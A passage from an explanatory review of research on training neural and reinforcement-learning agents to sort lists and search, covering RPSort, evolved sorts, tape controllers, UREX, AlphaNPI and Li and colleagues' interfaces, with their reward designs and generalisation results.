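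White and colleagues use this behaviour to prove that the program sorts lists of any length. The proof also requires that the passes eventually run out of swaps. This must happen because each swap moves a larger item behind a smaller one, which reduces the number of inversions, and a list of n items has at most n(n − 1)/2 inversions.

The published policy never stops on a list with a single item, a case the proof misses. The first advance takes j off the end while i is still at 0, so the policy resets j to 0, advances it again, and repeats this forever. On lists of two or more items, i can still be at 0 at that point only if every comparison in the pass led to a swap, and then another pass is the right response. Advancing i first would have worked in both cases, but it takes two more actions on the longer lists, and discounting favours the shorter route. The failure matters little in practice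 and is easy to fix, but it comes from a small shortcut in a policy that passed every test on lists of four.

The researchers also counted comparisons on 100,000 random lists with lengths from 100 to 1,000. On average, RPSort needed fewer than bubble sort or selection sort. It needed more than insertion sort on the shortest lists, but fewer once the lists reached a length somewhere between 150 and 175 items. The researchers compared it only with simple sorts like these, not with merge sort or quicksort.

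### What the flags and the swap reward give away

RPSort's only information about the items is the flag for whether list[i] > list[j], which makes it a comparison sort. The numeric range of the training list therefore has no effect on what it learns, and it cannot use the shortcut of mapping values directly to positions.

The other flags similarly hide the list's length. An index is either at the start, off the end, or somewhere in between, so the second place in a list of four looks the same as the five-hundredth in a list of a thousand. The agent cannot learn to turn back at position 4, since no flag marks that position. A longer list produces almost no situations that a list of four doesn't, so a policy that handles the short list correctly has few ways to go wrong on the long one. White and colleagues designed the state for this purpose. They point out that a system that could see the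 data itself would memorise specific lists.

The designers solved part of the problem in advance by deciding that a sort needs two positions, a comparison between them, and a way to detect the ends of the list. They did not supply a loop or an instruction that puts two items in order, so the agent had to build both from simpler actions.

The swap reward is also a substantial hint. It indicates which swaps are good, and making good swaps until none is left will sort the list. The agent still had to learn how to move the indices so that it reaches every pair of neighbours, and when to stop. Learning when to stop is harder, since the agent can't see whether the list is sorted. It had to discover that a full pass without swaps means the list is sorted.

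This reward does not have the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be safe. Swapping a pair and swapping it back earns nothing in total, so an agent cannot gain by repeating those two swaps. But every good swap earns 10 points regardless of how far apart the items are. Sorting 3, 2, 1 with three swaps of neighbours earns 30 points, and swapping the two ends then restores the original list and loses 10. Without discounting, an agent could repeat this cycle forever and gain 20 points per round. With the discount factors White and colleagues used, between 0.6 and 0.9, the endless cycle is worth less than the 100 points for stopping once the list is sorted.

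### Evolved sorts and the size of programs

Kinnear had already used genetic programming in 1993 to produce general sorting programs from scores. This method starts with random programs, scores each one, and forms new programs by recombining and altering those that score well. White and colleagues describe one run that used 1,000 programs over 49 generations and tested each program on 55 random lists. The programs' building blocks were more powerful than RPSort's actions. They included a loop and, in some experiments, an operation that puts two items in order.

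The evolved programs tended to grow quickly, and many that sorted the test lists failed on others. Kinnear found that the smaller successful programs were more general, so he subtracted points for size. A large enough penalty seemed to guarantee at least one general sort in the final population, and the fittest program was a bubble sort. In 2009, David R. White reported reproducing the work without trouble. A small program has less room for special cases that happen to fit the test lists, so it has to treat many lists in the same way. RPSort needed no separate penalty because its flags left little room for special cases and discounting favoured short runs.

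### Neural networks that read and write tapes

Hand-made flags are practical only when the designer knows what the algorithm will need to observe. A neural network with memory can learn what to keep track of. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, trained such a network, called the controller, to move a reading head along a tape of symbols and write an answer on another tape.

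The controller learned only its head movements from reward, using REINFORCE rather than Q-learning. REINFORCE runs the policy and then makes the chosen actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earned, without keeping a table of estimates. The controller learned from the correct answers which symbols to write.

The five tasks were copying, reversing, removing repeated symbols, writing out several copies, and reversing while the input head moved only forwards. For the last task, the controller also had a memory tape. A standard recurrent network, an LSTM, learned only to copy and to remove repetitions. A controller with a built-in route for passing input symbols straight to the memory and the output learned all five, though Zaremba and Sutskever concede that this design is not a generic solution. Both controllers had to train on short sequences before longer ones, since training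 on long ones from the start failed completely.

Zaremba and Sutskever list sorting among the tasks that proved too difficult. Their network performed reasonably well on it, but used what they call an "ad-hoc algorithm" that relied too much on the controller's internal memory. They also could not get long addition to work, even in base 3.

### Why standard Q-learning failed on tapes

In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2016) returned to Q-learning, using similar tapes as well as grids, on which the head can also move up and down. The controller earned a reward of 1 for each correct symbol, and the run ended at its first mistake. As before, it learned which symbols to write from the correct answers. To add two numbers, it had to memorise the sums of single digits, find a path across the grid, and remember the carry. The researchers estimated that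 there are about 10^262 candidate machines for addition, far too many to try one by one.

They trained each version ten times and counted a run as successful if it solved 50 test problems of the given length without a mistake. The table compares standard Q-learning with a version with three modifications. "Walking" means copying the symbols that lie in the direction of an arrow. A feed-forward network, unlike a recurrent one, has no memory of earlier steps.

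| Task | Controller | Standard, 100 digits | Modified, 100 digits | Modified, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Recurrent | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversing | Feed-forward | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Walking | Feed-forward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two numbers | Recurrent | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers | Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding three numbers, easier early examples | Recurrent | 80% | 80% | 60% |
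| Multiplying by one digit | Recurrent | 0% | 100% | 0% |

One reason for the failures is that the correct Q-values depend on length. With a reward of 1 per symbol, the best action is worth 100 at the start of a 100-symbol answer and 1 at the end. A network trained on three-symbol answers has never had to predict 100. Zaremba and colleagues therefore divided each Q-value by the number of symbols still to be written. If the controller writes a correct symbol when ten remain, its new estimate is 1/10 for the reward plus 9/10 of the next state's value. When that value is 1, the estimate is also 1, so the best action is worth 1 in every state at every length. This change alone raised the success rate on multiplication from 0 to 100 per cent at 100 digits. But the number of remaining symbols comes from the correct answer, and the researchers acknowledge that using it is a weak form of supervision.

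Another difficulty arose early in training, when the controller could move its head correctly but still write the wrong symbol because it had not yet learned which symbol to write. It then received no reward for the correct move, and its low estimate of that move's value persisted after its symbols had improved. A variant of Q-learning called Watkins's Q(λ) fixed this. It adds up the rewards the controller received while following its own best choices and uses an estimate only for what comes after. Since the controller chose randomly 5 per cent of the time, these stretches averaged about 20 steps. With Q(λ), the feed-forward controller's success rate on reversing and walking rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

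The last modification addresses value estimates that can stay too high for actions the agent rarely tries. After the rescaling, the right action should have a value of 1 and every other action 0, so the values should sum to 1. The researchers therefore added a penalty of κ(ΣQ − 1)², where the sum runs over all actions and κ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty helped most on longer inputs. It raised the success rate for adding two numbers from 60 to 100 per cent at 100 digits, and from 40 to 100 per cent at 1,000 digits.

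Zaremba and colleagues also found that a frequent reward can be worse than a rare one. In binary, a controller that reads the wrong digits still writes the right digit about half the time, so it is rewarded for bad moves. The median training time for addition was 250 minutes in base 2, compared with 14.5 in base 4 and 21.1 in base 10.

The addition results are more reassuring than the Neural GPU's perfect scores on random sums. The head visits one column at a time, so the controller only has to store the latest carry, and a rule that is right for one column works for a carry chain of any length. But accuracy on the harder tasks began to drop at thousands of digits. The controller's memory uses continuous numbers, which only approximate the few distinct states of an exact machine.

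### Memory as a way to overfit

In all ten runs, the recurrent controller failed to reverse sequences, even with every modification. To find out whether reward was the problem, Zaremba and colleagues trained controllers on the correct actions instead, and the same weakness appeared.

A correct machine for reversing a sequence needs only two states. In the first, it moves right until it reads the symbol that marks the end. In the second, it moves left and copies what it reads. On sequences of at most ten symbols, a machine that counts its steps can produce the same actions. It has one state for "first step to the right", another for "second step to the right", and so on, and it uses the count to help decide when to turn. A network with memory can represent either machine, and the correct actions don't favour the one with two states.

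The researchers compared the controllers' internal states on sequences longer than any in training. The feed-forward network had two clearly separate groups of states, one for each direction of movement. This separation was looser in the recurrent networks and weakened as network size increased. The recurrent networks had learned to predict a turn within ten steps, and when the end marker did not appear by then, they no longer clearly favored either direction. The feed-forward network could not make this mistake because it could not count steps.

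More memory also made standard Q-learning worse on other tasks. The success rate for copying 100 symbols was 90 per cent with 200 units, 60 per cent with 400 and 30 per cent with 600. The feed-forward network had too little memory to store a carry, so it failed completely at addition. No single controller solved all six tasks.

Kinnear's large programs had failed in much the same way, by using spare capacity to fit the practice problems. Showing the learner every correct action didn't prevent this failure here. On these tasks, the choice between reward and imitation mattered less than whether the controller could represent the length of its training inputs.

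### Searching for rare successes

The controller in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016) relied more fully on reward, learning both its movements and its output symbols from a reward given only at the end of each run. This reward still gave partial credit, adding 1 for each correct symbol and subtracting 0.5 for the mistake that ended the run.

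Successes are rare when the reward comes so late, and an agent that explores at random may forget the few it has. The paper's method, UREX, gives extra weight to successes that are unlikely under the current policy. For each input, it samples ten action sequences and weights them in proportion to exp(r/τ)/π, where r is the reward, π is the sequence's probability under the current policy, and τ is a constant. If two sequences earn the same reward but have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the rarer one gets 100 times the weight. Training combines this weighted term with ordinary REINFORCE.

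Nachum and colleagues compared UREX with standard one-step Q-learning and with a version of REINFORCE that adds a bonus for varied actions. The table lists the number of successful runs out of five with the best settings.

| Task | Q-learning | REINFORCE with bonus | UREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Repeated copying | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reversing | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Addition in base 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
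| Binary search | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Q-learning did badly even though it was the only method that received a reward after every step. It lacked the modifications that Zaremba and colleagues had needed, so the result is weak evidence of what a better version could do.

The training inputs for addition were at most 33 characters long, and some of the resulting controllers correctly added 2,000-digit numbers in all 100 random tests. Of 60 controllers trained with various settings and seeds, 18 reached the score that counted as success on the training task, but only five worked at 2,000 digits. With the best settings, all five runs succeeded in training and two generalised. As with the Neural GPU, a good training score did not mean that a controller had learned to add.

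In *Learning to solve arithmetic problems with a virtual abacus*, Petruzzellis, Chen and Testolin (2023) used reward to train agents to add and subtract by moving the beads of a simulated abacus. The agents' error rate stayed below 1 per cent on numbers much longer than those in training, though they may still fail on long carries.

The binary search task tested whether reward would lead to a method that was efficient as well as correct. The agent had to find a number in a sorted list of n items, with n between 32 and 512. It could compare the number with the item at any position it had calculated by adding one, halving, or averaging. It had at most 2n + 1 steps, and finding the number at step t earned a reward of 10(1 − t/(2n + 1)). Checking every item in turn earns 5 on average, while repeatedly halving the range earns more than 9.55. A run counted as successful if its average reward was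 at least 9.

The successful agents all halved the range a few times and then checked the remaining items one by one, rather than learning a proper binary search. On longer lists, their running time therefore grows almost in proportion to the list length n rather than to log n.

The reward gave the agents little incentive to use fewer steps. For 512 items, a binary search needs at most 19 steps and earns at least 9.81. An agent that took 50 steps would still earn 9.51, and one that took 102 steps would just reach the passing score of 9. The two methods differ greatly only on lists much longer than those in training, and the agents received no reward on those longer lists.

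## AlphaNPI and bubble sort from pass-or-fail reward

Zaremba and Sutskever's controllers chose every small move and never learned a proper sort. AlphaNPI, a 2019 system, learned bubble sort by building it out of smaller programs, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is based on the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), the network that Reed and de Freitas had trained on bubble-sort traces.

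### Programs that call other programs

NPI runs every program with the same recurrent network. Each program has its own vector of learned numbers, which identifies it to the network. At each step, the network receives this vector and the items under its pointers, then either calls another program or ends the current one. When it calls a program, the system saves the network's memory, starts the new program with a blank memory, and restores the saved memory when the new program ends.

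In NPI's bubble sort, the main program alternates between BUBBLE, which sweeps through the list once, and RESET, which returns the pointers to the start. BUBBLE calls BSTEP for each pair of neighbours. BSTEP calls COMPSWAP, which swaps the pair if it is out of order, and RSHIFT, which moves both pointers one place right. The traces show the calls at every level, so one list provides many short examples. With eight traces, NPI could sort lists of 20 numbers almost perfectly, while a standard sequence-to-sequence network needed more than 250 examples.

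A sweep still takes more steps on a longer list. On 100 items, BUBBLE has to call BSTEP 99 times, carrying its memory from each call to the next. A network trained on lists of up to 20 items has never run BUBBLE for that long, which probably explains why NPI's sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps at length 60.

### A proof for lists of every length

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) solved this problem by changing the traces but not the network. In the new traces, BSTEP handles one pair, moves the pointers, and then calls itself. Each call starts with a blank memory and lasts only a few steps, so the network cannot count how far along the list it is.

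They trained networks on 100 traces of lists with at most two numbers and tested them on 30 random lists of each length. With ordinary traces, the network sorted two of the 30 lists of three numbers. When only the main program called itself, the network sorted seven. When all three loops were recursive, it sorted every list at every length tested, up to 90. In a second experiment, the training lists had six or seven numbers. The network trained on ordinary traces then sorted 87 per cent of lists of seven, 7 per cent of lists of eight, and none of nine or more, while the recursive one again made no mistakes.

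Short calls also make a proof possible. In the version that Cai and colleagues verified, the network receives the result of comparing two items instead of the items themselves. It also receives flags for whether each pointer is inside the list and whether the sweeps are complete. Since these inputs are all yes or no and each call is short, only a finite set V of input sequences can occur within a call. Let P(i) be bubble sort's next step after the sequence i, and M(i) the network's. The proof requires that

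M(i) = P(i) for every i in V.

If this holds, the network's first step on any list is correct and leads to another situation covered by V, where the next step is also correct, and so on until the list is sorted. Bubble sort on a single list of ten numbers produces every sequence in V, so Cai and colleagues only had to run the network on that list and compare its trace with the correct one. This check would not work for a network that loops, because longer lists keep producing longer input sequences.

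The proof covers the network together with its interface. The environment, rather than the network, compares the items, moves the pointers exactly, counts the sweeps, and signals when there have been enough. In an earlier version, the network received the digits themselves, which made V so large that Cai and colleagues changed the interface. The recursion came from the traces, and they left finding a network that could discover it to future work.

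### Reward instead of traces

Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, tried to train such networks with REINFORCE. Their network had a simpler job than NPI's. It had to learn three templates: doing things in order, choosing between two things, and repeating something until a condition changes. Each task ended with a reward of +1 or −1, minus a small penalty per step. Plain REINFORCE learned all three templates in only 7 of 100 runs. Practising the weakest template more often and starting with easier versions of each task raised this to 91.

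A recursive NPI failed on the final tasks in all 100 runs, even with both aids. However, its task was considerably harder. It had to learn at least six programs at once and choose among at least eight calls at each step, while the new design had three templates and four calls.

Xiao and colleagues' own network later learned a sorting algorithm one part at a time. In the last stage, it succeeded in 62 of 100 runs. Some runs produced bubble sort and others selection sort, because the inner step was rewarded only for finding the largest item, which both methods do.

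Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, describe AlphaNPI as the first effective training of NPI by reinforcement learning. That is fair for the standard design, though Xiao and colleagues had already taught a modified one to sort. AlphaNPI replaces the traces with a library of programs and a test for each. Its basic actions are moving either pointer left or right, swapping the two items under the pointers, and stopping. From these it has to learn six programs:

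| Level | Program | Task | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RSHIFT | Move both pointers one place right | Pointers not at the right end |
| 1 | LSHIFT | Move both pointers one place left | Pointers not at the left end |
| 1 | COMPSWAP | Put two neighbours in order | Pointers on neighbours or on the same item |
| 2 | BUBBLE | Sweep once along the list | Both pointers at the left end |
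| 2 | RESET | Take both pointers to the left end | Pointers not at the left end |
| 3 | BUBBLESORT | Sort the list | Both pointers at the left end |

A program can start only when its preconditions hold. When it stops, its postcondition tests the result, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A program can call the basic actions and any lower-level program. In the recursive version, BUBBLE, RESET and BUBBLESORT can also call themselves.

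Training follows a curriculum. It starts with level 1 and opens the next level when the agent's average reward on every program so far reaches 0.97. The agent trains more often on programs it fails more often.

A beginner would almost never pass the test for a full sort by chance, so AlphaNPI searches before it acts. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Before each action in training, the agent runs 200 simulations, which try out sequences of actions and then return the environment to its earlier state. In state e, a simulation chooses the action a with the highest value of

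Q(e, a) + c · P(e, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(e, a)) + L

Here Q is the action's value from earlier simulations, P is the probability the network gives it, and N is the number of times simulations have tried it. ΣN is the sum over all actions available in that state, and c is a constant. The middle term is large when the network gives an action a high probability but the search has rarely tried it. L is larger for programs close to the current level, so BUBBLESORT tends to call BUBBLE instead of moving pointers itself.

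A simulation ends when it reaches a new state, and the network estimates that state's value. If the simulation stops the program first, the test gives the actual result, and the search counts a failure as −1. After the simulations, the agent favours the actions they tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to predict how strongly the search favoured each action, as well as the final reward. The network therefore learns by imitation, but it imitates a search based on its own predictions and the tests rather than a program that can already sort.

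### One episode

Suppose the agent has learned the first two levels and starts BUBBLESORT on the list 2, 3, 1, with both pointers at the left end. The preconditions rule out five of the eleven possible calls and actions, so the agent can call BUBBLE, RSHIFT or COMPSWAP, move either pointer right, or stop. A simulation that stops immediately fails the test, so the search tries the other options. A simulation that calls BUBBLE starts a separate, smaller search to carry out the sweep.

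A successful run looks like this:

| Choice | Effect | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BUBBLE | 2 and 3 stay, 3 and 1 change places | 2, 1, 3 |
| RESET | The pointers return to the left end | 2, 1, 3 |
| BUBBLE | 2 and 1 change places, 2 and 3 stay | 1, 2, 3 |
| STOP | The list passes the test, and the reward is 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The network then trains on these four choices, each paired with the final reward of 1. If a sweep had failed its own test, the agent would have discarded the whole run, since BUBBLESORT's choices might have been correct and the run might have failed only because of BUBBLE. Pierrot and colleagues found that training was unstable without this rule.

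The levels make the search much shorter. A sweep of n items takes about 3n basic actions and a reset about 2n, so bubble sort takes about 5n² actions. With BUBBLE and RESET available, it takes about 2n choices. For seven items, the agent has to find a sequence of about 14 choices instead of 245.

### Results with and without search

Pierrot and colleagues trained the iterative version on lists of 2 to 7 digits and the recursive version on lists of 2 to 4. Training took about two hours on a laptop. They tested both versions on 40 random lists of each length, either with a short search before each action or using the network alone. The table shows how many of the 40 lists each version sorted.

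| Version | 10 digits | 20 digits | 60 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, with search | 40 | 40 | 38 | 16 |
| Iterative, network alone | 34 | 34 | 16 | 4 |
| Recursive, with search | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recursive, network alone | 28 | 24 | 14 | 4 |

With search, the iterative version sorted 38 of 40 lists at more than eight times its longest training length, but only 16 of 40 at length 100. Like the original NPI, it has to keep its memory intact through a whole sweep, and sweeps of 100 items are far longer than any in training. The recursive version avoids this problem and sorted all 40 lists. This is much weaker evidence than the proof by Cai and colleagues, because 40 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

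Pierrot and colleagues did give a proof for another task, the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. After training on two disks, the agent solved the puzzle by calling itself twice on the puzzle without the largest disk. It can observe whether there is only one disk, but not how many there are in total. So if these calls succeed on n − 1 disks, the agent observes the same sequence with n disks as with two, takes the same actions, and solves the puzzle. The argument is clearest for the network alone, because simulations can reach positions that occur only in larger puzzles. The network alone also solved every test puzzle, up to 12 disks.

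### How much of bubble sort the designers supplied

AlphaNPI is never shown a correct step, but its tests specify bubble sort part by part. The names of the programs don't help the network, because it receives only a learned vector for each. However, the designers decided that a sort consists of sweeps and returns and that a sweep consists of putting neighbours in order, and they defined what each part should achieve. A programmer who had never heard of bubble sort could write it from the table of programs. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review of the paper described the method as "really, less-supervised" rather than unsupervised.

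The preconditions settle much of what remains. BUBBLE starts at the left end and finishes at the right, so the agent can't call it twice in a row, and it can't call RESET from the left end. The network also receives a flag that shows whether the list is sorted. BUBBLESORT therefore needs only three rules:

- If the list is sorted, stop.
- If it is not and the pointers are at the left end, call BUBBLE.
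- Otherwise, call RESET.

The sorted flag is a large hint. To set it, the environment may have to compare every pair of neighbours in the list, which is as much work as a full sweep. White and colleagues' RPSort had to learn when to stop without such a flag.

AlphaNPI still had to learn to combine pointer moves and swaps into a sweep that continues to the end of a list of any length. It also had to learn which digits are larger than others, because it receives the two digits rather than the result of comparing them. The learned program is therefore not a comparison sort and cannot sort numbers above 9.

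The recursive version received more help. When one of its programs calls itself, the environment presents a shorter part of the list as if it were the whole list, so the designers had already decided how to break the problem down. On short lists the search easily finds solutions without recursion, so Pierrot and colleagues subtracted 0.9 from the reward for those solutions, which could leave a correct sort with almost no reward.

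To measure how much the hierarchy contributed, they also trained AlphaNPI to sort with basic actions only, on lists of up to four digits. With search, it sorted 94 per cent of lists of three, 42 per cent of lists of four (the longest it had trained on), 10 per cent of lists of five, and 1 per cent of lists of six. If the digits are independent random draws, about 0.5 per cent of lists of six are already in order, so an agent that stopped immediately would do nearly as well at that length. This was the only version that learned solely from pass or fail on the whole sort, and AlphaNPI learned to sort well only when the designers also rewarded the parts.

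### The network and the search

The network alone sorted 34 of 40 lists of 20 digits after training on lists of at most seven, so it did much more than memorize short lists. But it didn't learn to sort reliably. The recursive network's memory is blank at the start of every call, so it faces only a limited number of different situations. If it handled all of them correctly, it would sort lists of every length. It sorted only 10 per cent of lists of length 100, so it gets some of these situations wrong, and a longer list is more likely to include one that it gets wrong.

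The training method may be partly responsible. AlphaNPI's network learned from individual steps, with its memory from earlier steps stored as a fixed input, so training could not directly teach it what to remember. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control* (2020) describes a follow-up system whose network trained on whole sequences instead, which made its updates more stable.

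At test time, the search runs only five simulations before each action. That is far too few to discover a sort from scratch, but enough to correct many of the network's mistakes. For example, if the network would stop too early, a simulation can show that stopping fails the test, and the agent can then choose another action. The search therefore uses the same pass-or-fail result during testing that provided the reward during training. It must also be able to return the environment to an earlier state after trying an action.

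The sorter that handled all 40 lists of 100 digits consists of the network, the search, the preconditions and the tests. This combination is workable for sorting because a program can easily copy a list and check whether it is in order. But insertion sort needs no trial runs and no test of its result, and the network without search could not match it even on lists of ten digits.

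## One sorting task with two interfaces

AlphaNPI's network could not sort long lists reliably without searching before each action. A year later, Li and colleagues built a sorter that used neither search nor memory. It learned from lists of 10 to 20 items and made no mistakes on lists of 1,000. Their first attempt, which could observe every comparison in the list at once, had failed on every 40-item list.

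### Every comparison at once

In this first attempt, which Li and colleagues call the full view, the network's input was a graph with a node for each position and a link between every pair of positions. Each link showed which position comes first and which item is larger. The network could swap the items at any two positions.

Sorting takes few moves with this much information. A hand-written teacher program swapped the smallest item into the first position if it wasn't already there, then did the same for the second smallest, and so on. The network learned to imitate this teacher on lists of 10 to 20 items. Li and colleagues then tested it on 100 random lists of each length, allowing n² steps for a list of n items.

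| Length | Lists sorted | Average steps | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 8.8 | 25 |
| 10 | 100% | 6.8 | 100 |
| 20 | 100% | 16.6 | 400 |
| 30 | 33% | 611.4 | 900 |
| 40 | 0% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 0% | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A failed run counts as n² steps in the average. At length 30, failures therefore contribute 603 of the 611.4 steps, and the remainder works out to about 25 steps for each list the network sorted. The teacher needs about 26 on a random list of that length. So the network either sorted a list about as quickly as its teacher or got stuck, rather than getting gradually slower on longer lists. It can easily get stuck without memory, because it tends to repeat a bad swap whenever the same arrangement returns.

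The network failed even at length 5. Five items are easier to sort than ten, so it must have learned something that depended on the training lengths. Li and colleagues also trained a network with reward in the full view, but it generalised only slightly better.

### Four index variables

The second interface gave the network much less information. It had four index variables, two starting at the left end of the list and two at the right. The input was 68 yes-or-no values, which showed how the variables' positions compared with one another, how the items at those positions compared, and how each of these items compared with its left and right neighbours. They also showed whether each variable was at either end of the list.

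The network had 28 possible actions. It could swap the item at a variable with its right neighbour, move a variable one place left or right, or set one variable to the position of another. That is enough for bubble sort, which needs only four rules if i starts at the left end and j at the right:

- If i is left of j and the item at i is larger than the next one, swap them.
- If i is left of j and those two items are in order, move i one place right.
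- If i and j are at the same position, move j one place left.
- If i is right of j, return i to the left end.

On the list 2, 3, 1, these rules move i, swap 3 and 1, move i again, move j, return i to the left end, and swap 2 and 1. No rule covers stopping, because the environment tracks how many neighbours are in order and ends the run when all of them are.

A small network trained by imitation in this interface sorted every test list at every length up to 1,000. Its input has 68 values whether the list has ten items or a thousand. As with RPSort's flags, a longer list requires many more steps but produces few new situations. But in the full view, the number of pairs grows from 190 for 20 items to 499,500 for 1,000, and the network has to combine them all into one decision.

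The lack of memory matters on long runs, where small errors in a network's memory could build up. This network's only record of the past is the list and the positions of the four variables, which the environment updates exactly. Its hundred-thousandth decision is therefore the same kind of problem as its first. Like Zaremba and colleagues' feed-forward controller, it also cannot count its steps.

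This doesn't guarantee a correct sort, because the network can still choose the wrong action in some situation. Li and colleagues point out that one could check a network trained by imitation by comparing its action with the teacher's on every possible input, as Cai and colleagues had done. They estimate that there are about 35 billion inputs, many of which may never occur. The training lists contained no ties, so the network never encountered equal neighbours in training, although its input has a value for that case.

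The designers also gave the learner considerable help. They chose the variables and actions by working out what known sorting algorithms need, and they acknowledge that the interfaces are "heavily inspired by the known algorithms". Finding a correct policy was still hard, because there are 28^35,000,000,000 ways to assign one of 28 actions to each of 35 billion inputs.

### What the reward measured

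Li and colleagues next used reward to look for faster algorithms. The agent received a constant penalty c for each step, and the run ended when the list was sorted or the agent reached the step limit. The total penalty for sorting a list in 200 steps was therefore about half the penalty for sorting it in 400. This reward gives an untrained agent almost no guidance, because every run that fails to sort the list within the limit receives the same total penalty.

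They tried two remedies. One was a shaped reward based on h, the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order. Each step earned the change in h, minus the usual cost:

rₜ = h(after) − h(before) − c

This is the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended, except that it leaves out the discount factor (0.99 or 0.999 in the sorting runs). It is a less reliable hint than a count of inversions. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, the neighbouring pairs 2, 4 and 1, 3 are in order, so h is 2. Swapping 4 and 1, the only neighbours out of order, gives 2, 1, 4, 3, where only 1 and 4 are in order, so h falls to 1. The agent loses a point for a useful swap that it would have been rewarded for under an inversion count.

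The other remedy was a small imitation term. In each state the agent reached, the teacher program gave the action it would have taken, and training made that action slightly more likely. The agent did not start as a copy of the teacher, and the term's weight of only 0.001 left the agent free to depart from the teacher when another action saved steps.

Agents trained without imitation needed the shaped reward, which gave credit for partial progress. Li and colleagues call this training reinforcement learning from scratch, but it does not show that the step cost alone would have been enough. The shaped reward helped agents learn to sort much sooner but made them more likely to settle on a slow method. The best agents used imitation and no shaping.

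### Reward alone found a quadratic sort

With the four-variable interface, any agent needs at least quadratic time on average. In a random list, each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs is out of order with probability 1/2, so on average n(n−1)/4 pairs are out of order. Swapping two neighbours fixes at most one of these pairs, so sorting 1,000 items takes at least 249,750 swaps on average, however much the agent can observe.

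Li and colleagues therefore built a third interface that made quicksort possible. Quicksort takes one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each part the same way. The new interface let the agent swap the items at any two variables and call either of two functions, which could call themselves and each other. The environment saved the variables' values during each call and restored them afterward. The agent also received the identity of the current function and its own previous action. It had to learn what each function should do, and it now had 2,096 possible actions.

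The table gives the average number of steps with the two interfaces. All of these programs and agents sorted every test list.

| Interface | Method | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Growth from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps | Insertion sort | 1,276 | 5,078 | 501,052 | 98.7 times |
| Neighbour swaps | Reward from scratch | 1,764 | 7,321 | 748,785 | 102.3 times |
| Neighbour swaps | Reward plus imitation | 1,229 | 4,981 | 500,057 | 100.4 times |
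| Functions | Quicksort | 789 | 1,840 | 27,634 | 15.0 times |
| Functions | Reward from scratch | 1,316 | 5,167 | 502,036 | 97.2 times |
| Functions | Reward plus imitation | 728 | 1,717 | 25,635 | 14.9 times |

When a list grows from 100 to 1,000 items, a running time proportional to n² grows by a factor of 100, and one proportional to n log n grows by a factor of 15 (10 × log(1,000)/log(100)). Training from scratch with reward therefore produced a quadratic sort, even with the interface that allowed quicksort. That sort's step counts are very close to those of insertion sort, and at 1,000 items it took 18 times as many steps as quicksort.

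The agent did have an incentive to find a faster algorithm. Li and colleagues trained it with this interface on lists of 30 to 50 items, because simple quadratic methods are faster than quicksort on very short lists. At 50 items, quicksort would have saved the agent about 500 steps per list. But quicksort was probably hard to learn, because an agent that already sorts by local moves gains nothing from a function call until it has also learned to divide the list around a pivot and call the function again on both parts. A partly learned quicksort is slower than a complete insertion sort and may not sort the list at all. The shaped reward may have made quicksort even harder to learn.

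With the imitation term, the agent needed 7 per cent fewer steps than its quicksort teacher at 1,000 items and 8 per cent fewer at 100,000. It sorted all 100 test lists of 100,000 items, which took three days because each list required about four million runs of the network. The n log n growth in steps came from the teacher, and reward reduced the number of steps without changing that growth rate.

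The gain over insertion sort was smaller. On lists of 100 to 1,000 items, the agent trained with reward and imitation saved about one step per item, which is 2 per cent of the total at length 100 and 0.2 per cent at length 1,000. Li and colleagues are right that the agent had found an algorithm different from its teacher's, but on long lists the two are almost equally fast.

These figures come from the best agents in a search over several training settings, so they show what the method can find but not how often it succeeds. They also count steps, not time, and running a network takes far longer than an ordinary comparison or swap. The proposed proof of correctness, which compares an agent with its teacher, cannot be used for agents that improve on the teacher. Li and colleagues left proving such agents correct to future work.

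### Correct on long lists but no longer fast

An agent's correctness can generalise even when its efficiency does not. Li and colleagues found an example in a second task, in which the agent had to find a given item in a sorted list or report that it was missing. The agent was shown how that item compared with the items at its index variables, and it could set a variable to the midpoint between two others. Each step reduced the reward, and a wrong answer brought a large penalty.

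| Method | 20 items | 50 items | 200 items | 500 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking items in turn | 9.7 | 23.3 | 106.7 | 220.7 | 446.6 |
| Binary search | 6.3 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| Reward from scratch | 4.3 | 9.9 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 168.6 |
| Reward plus imitation | 4.1 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 85.8 |

All four methods gave the right answer every time. On lists of 20, both agents took fewer steps than binary search. But going from 500 to 1,000 items roughly doubled the agents' steps, while adding fewer than three to binary search. Even the agent with binary search as its teacher learned a method whose time grows linearly on long lists. Nachum and colleagues' search agents had done the same.

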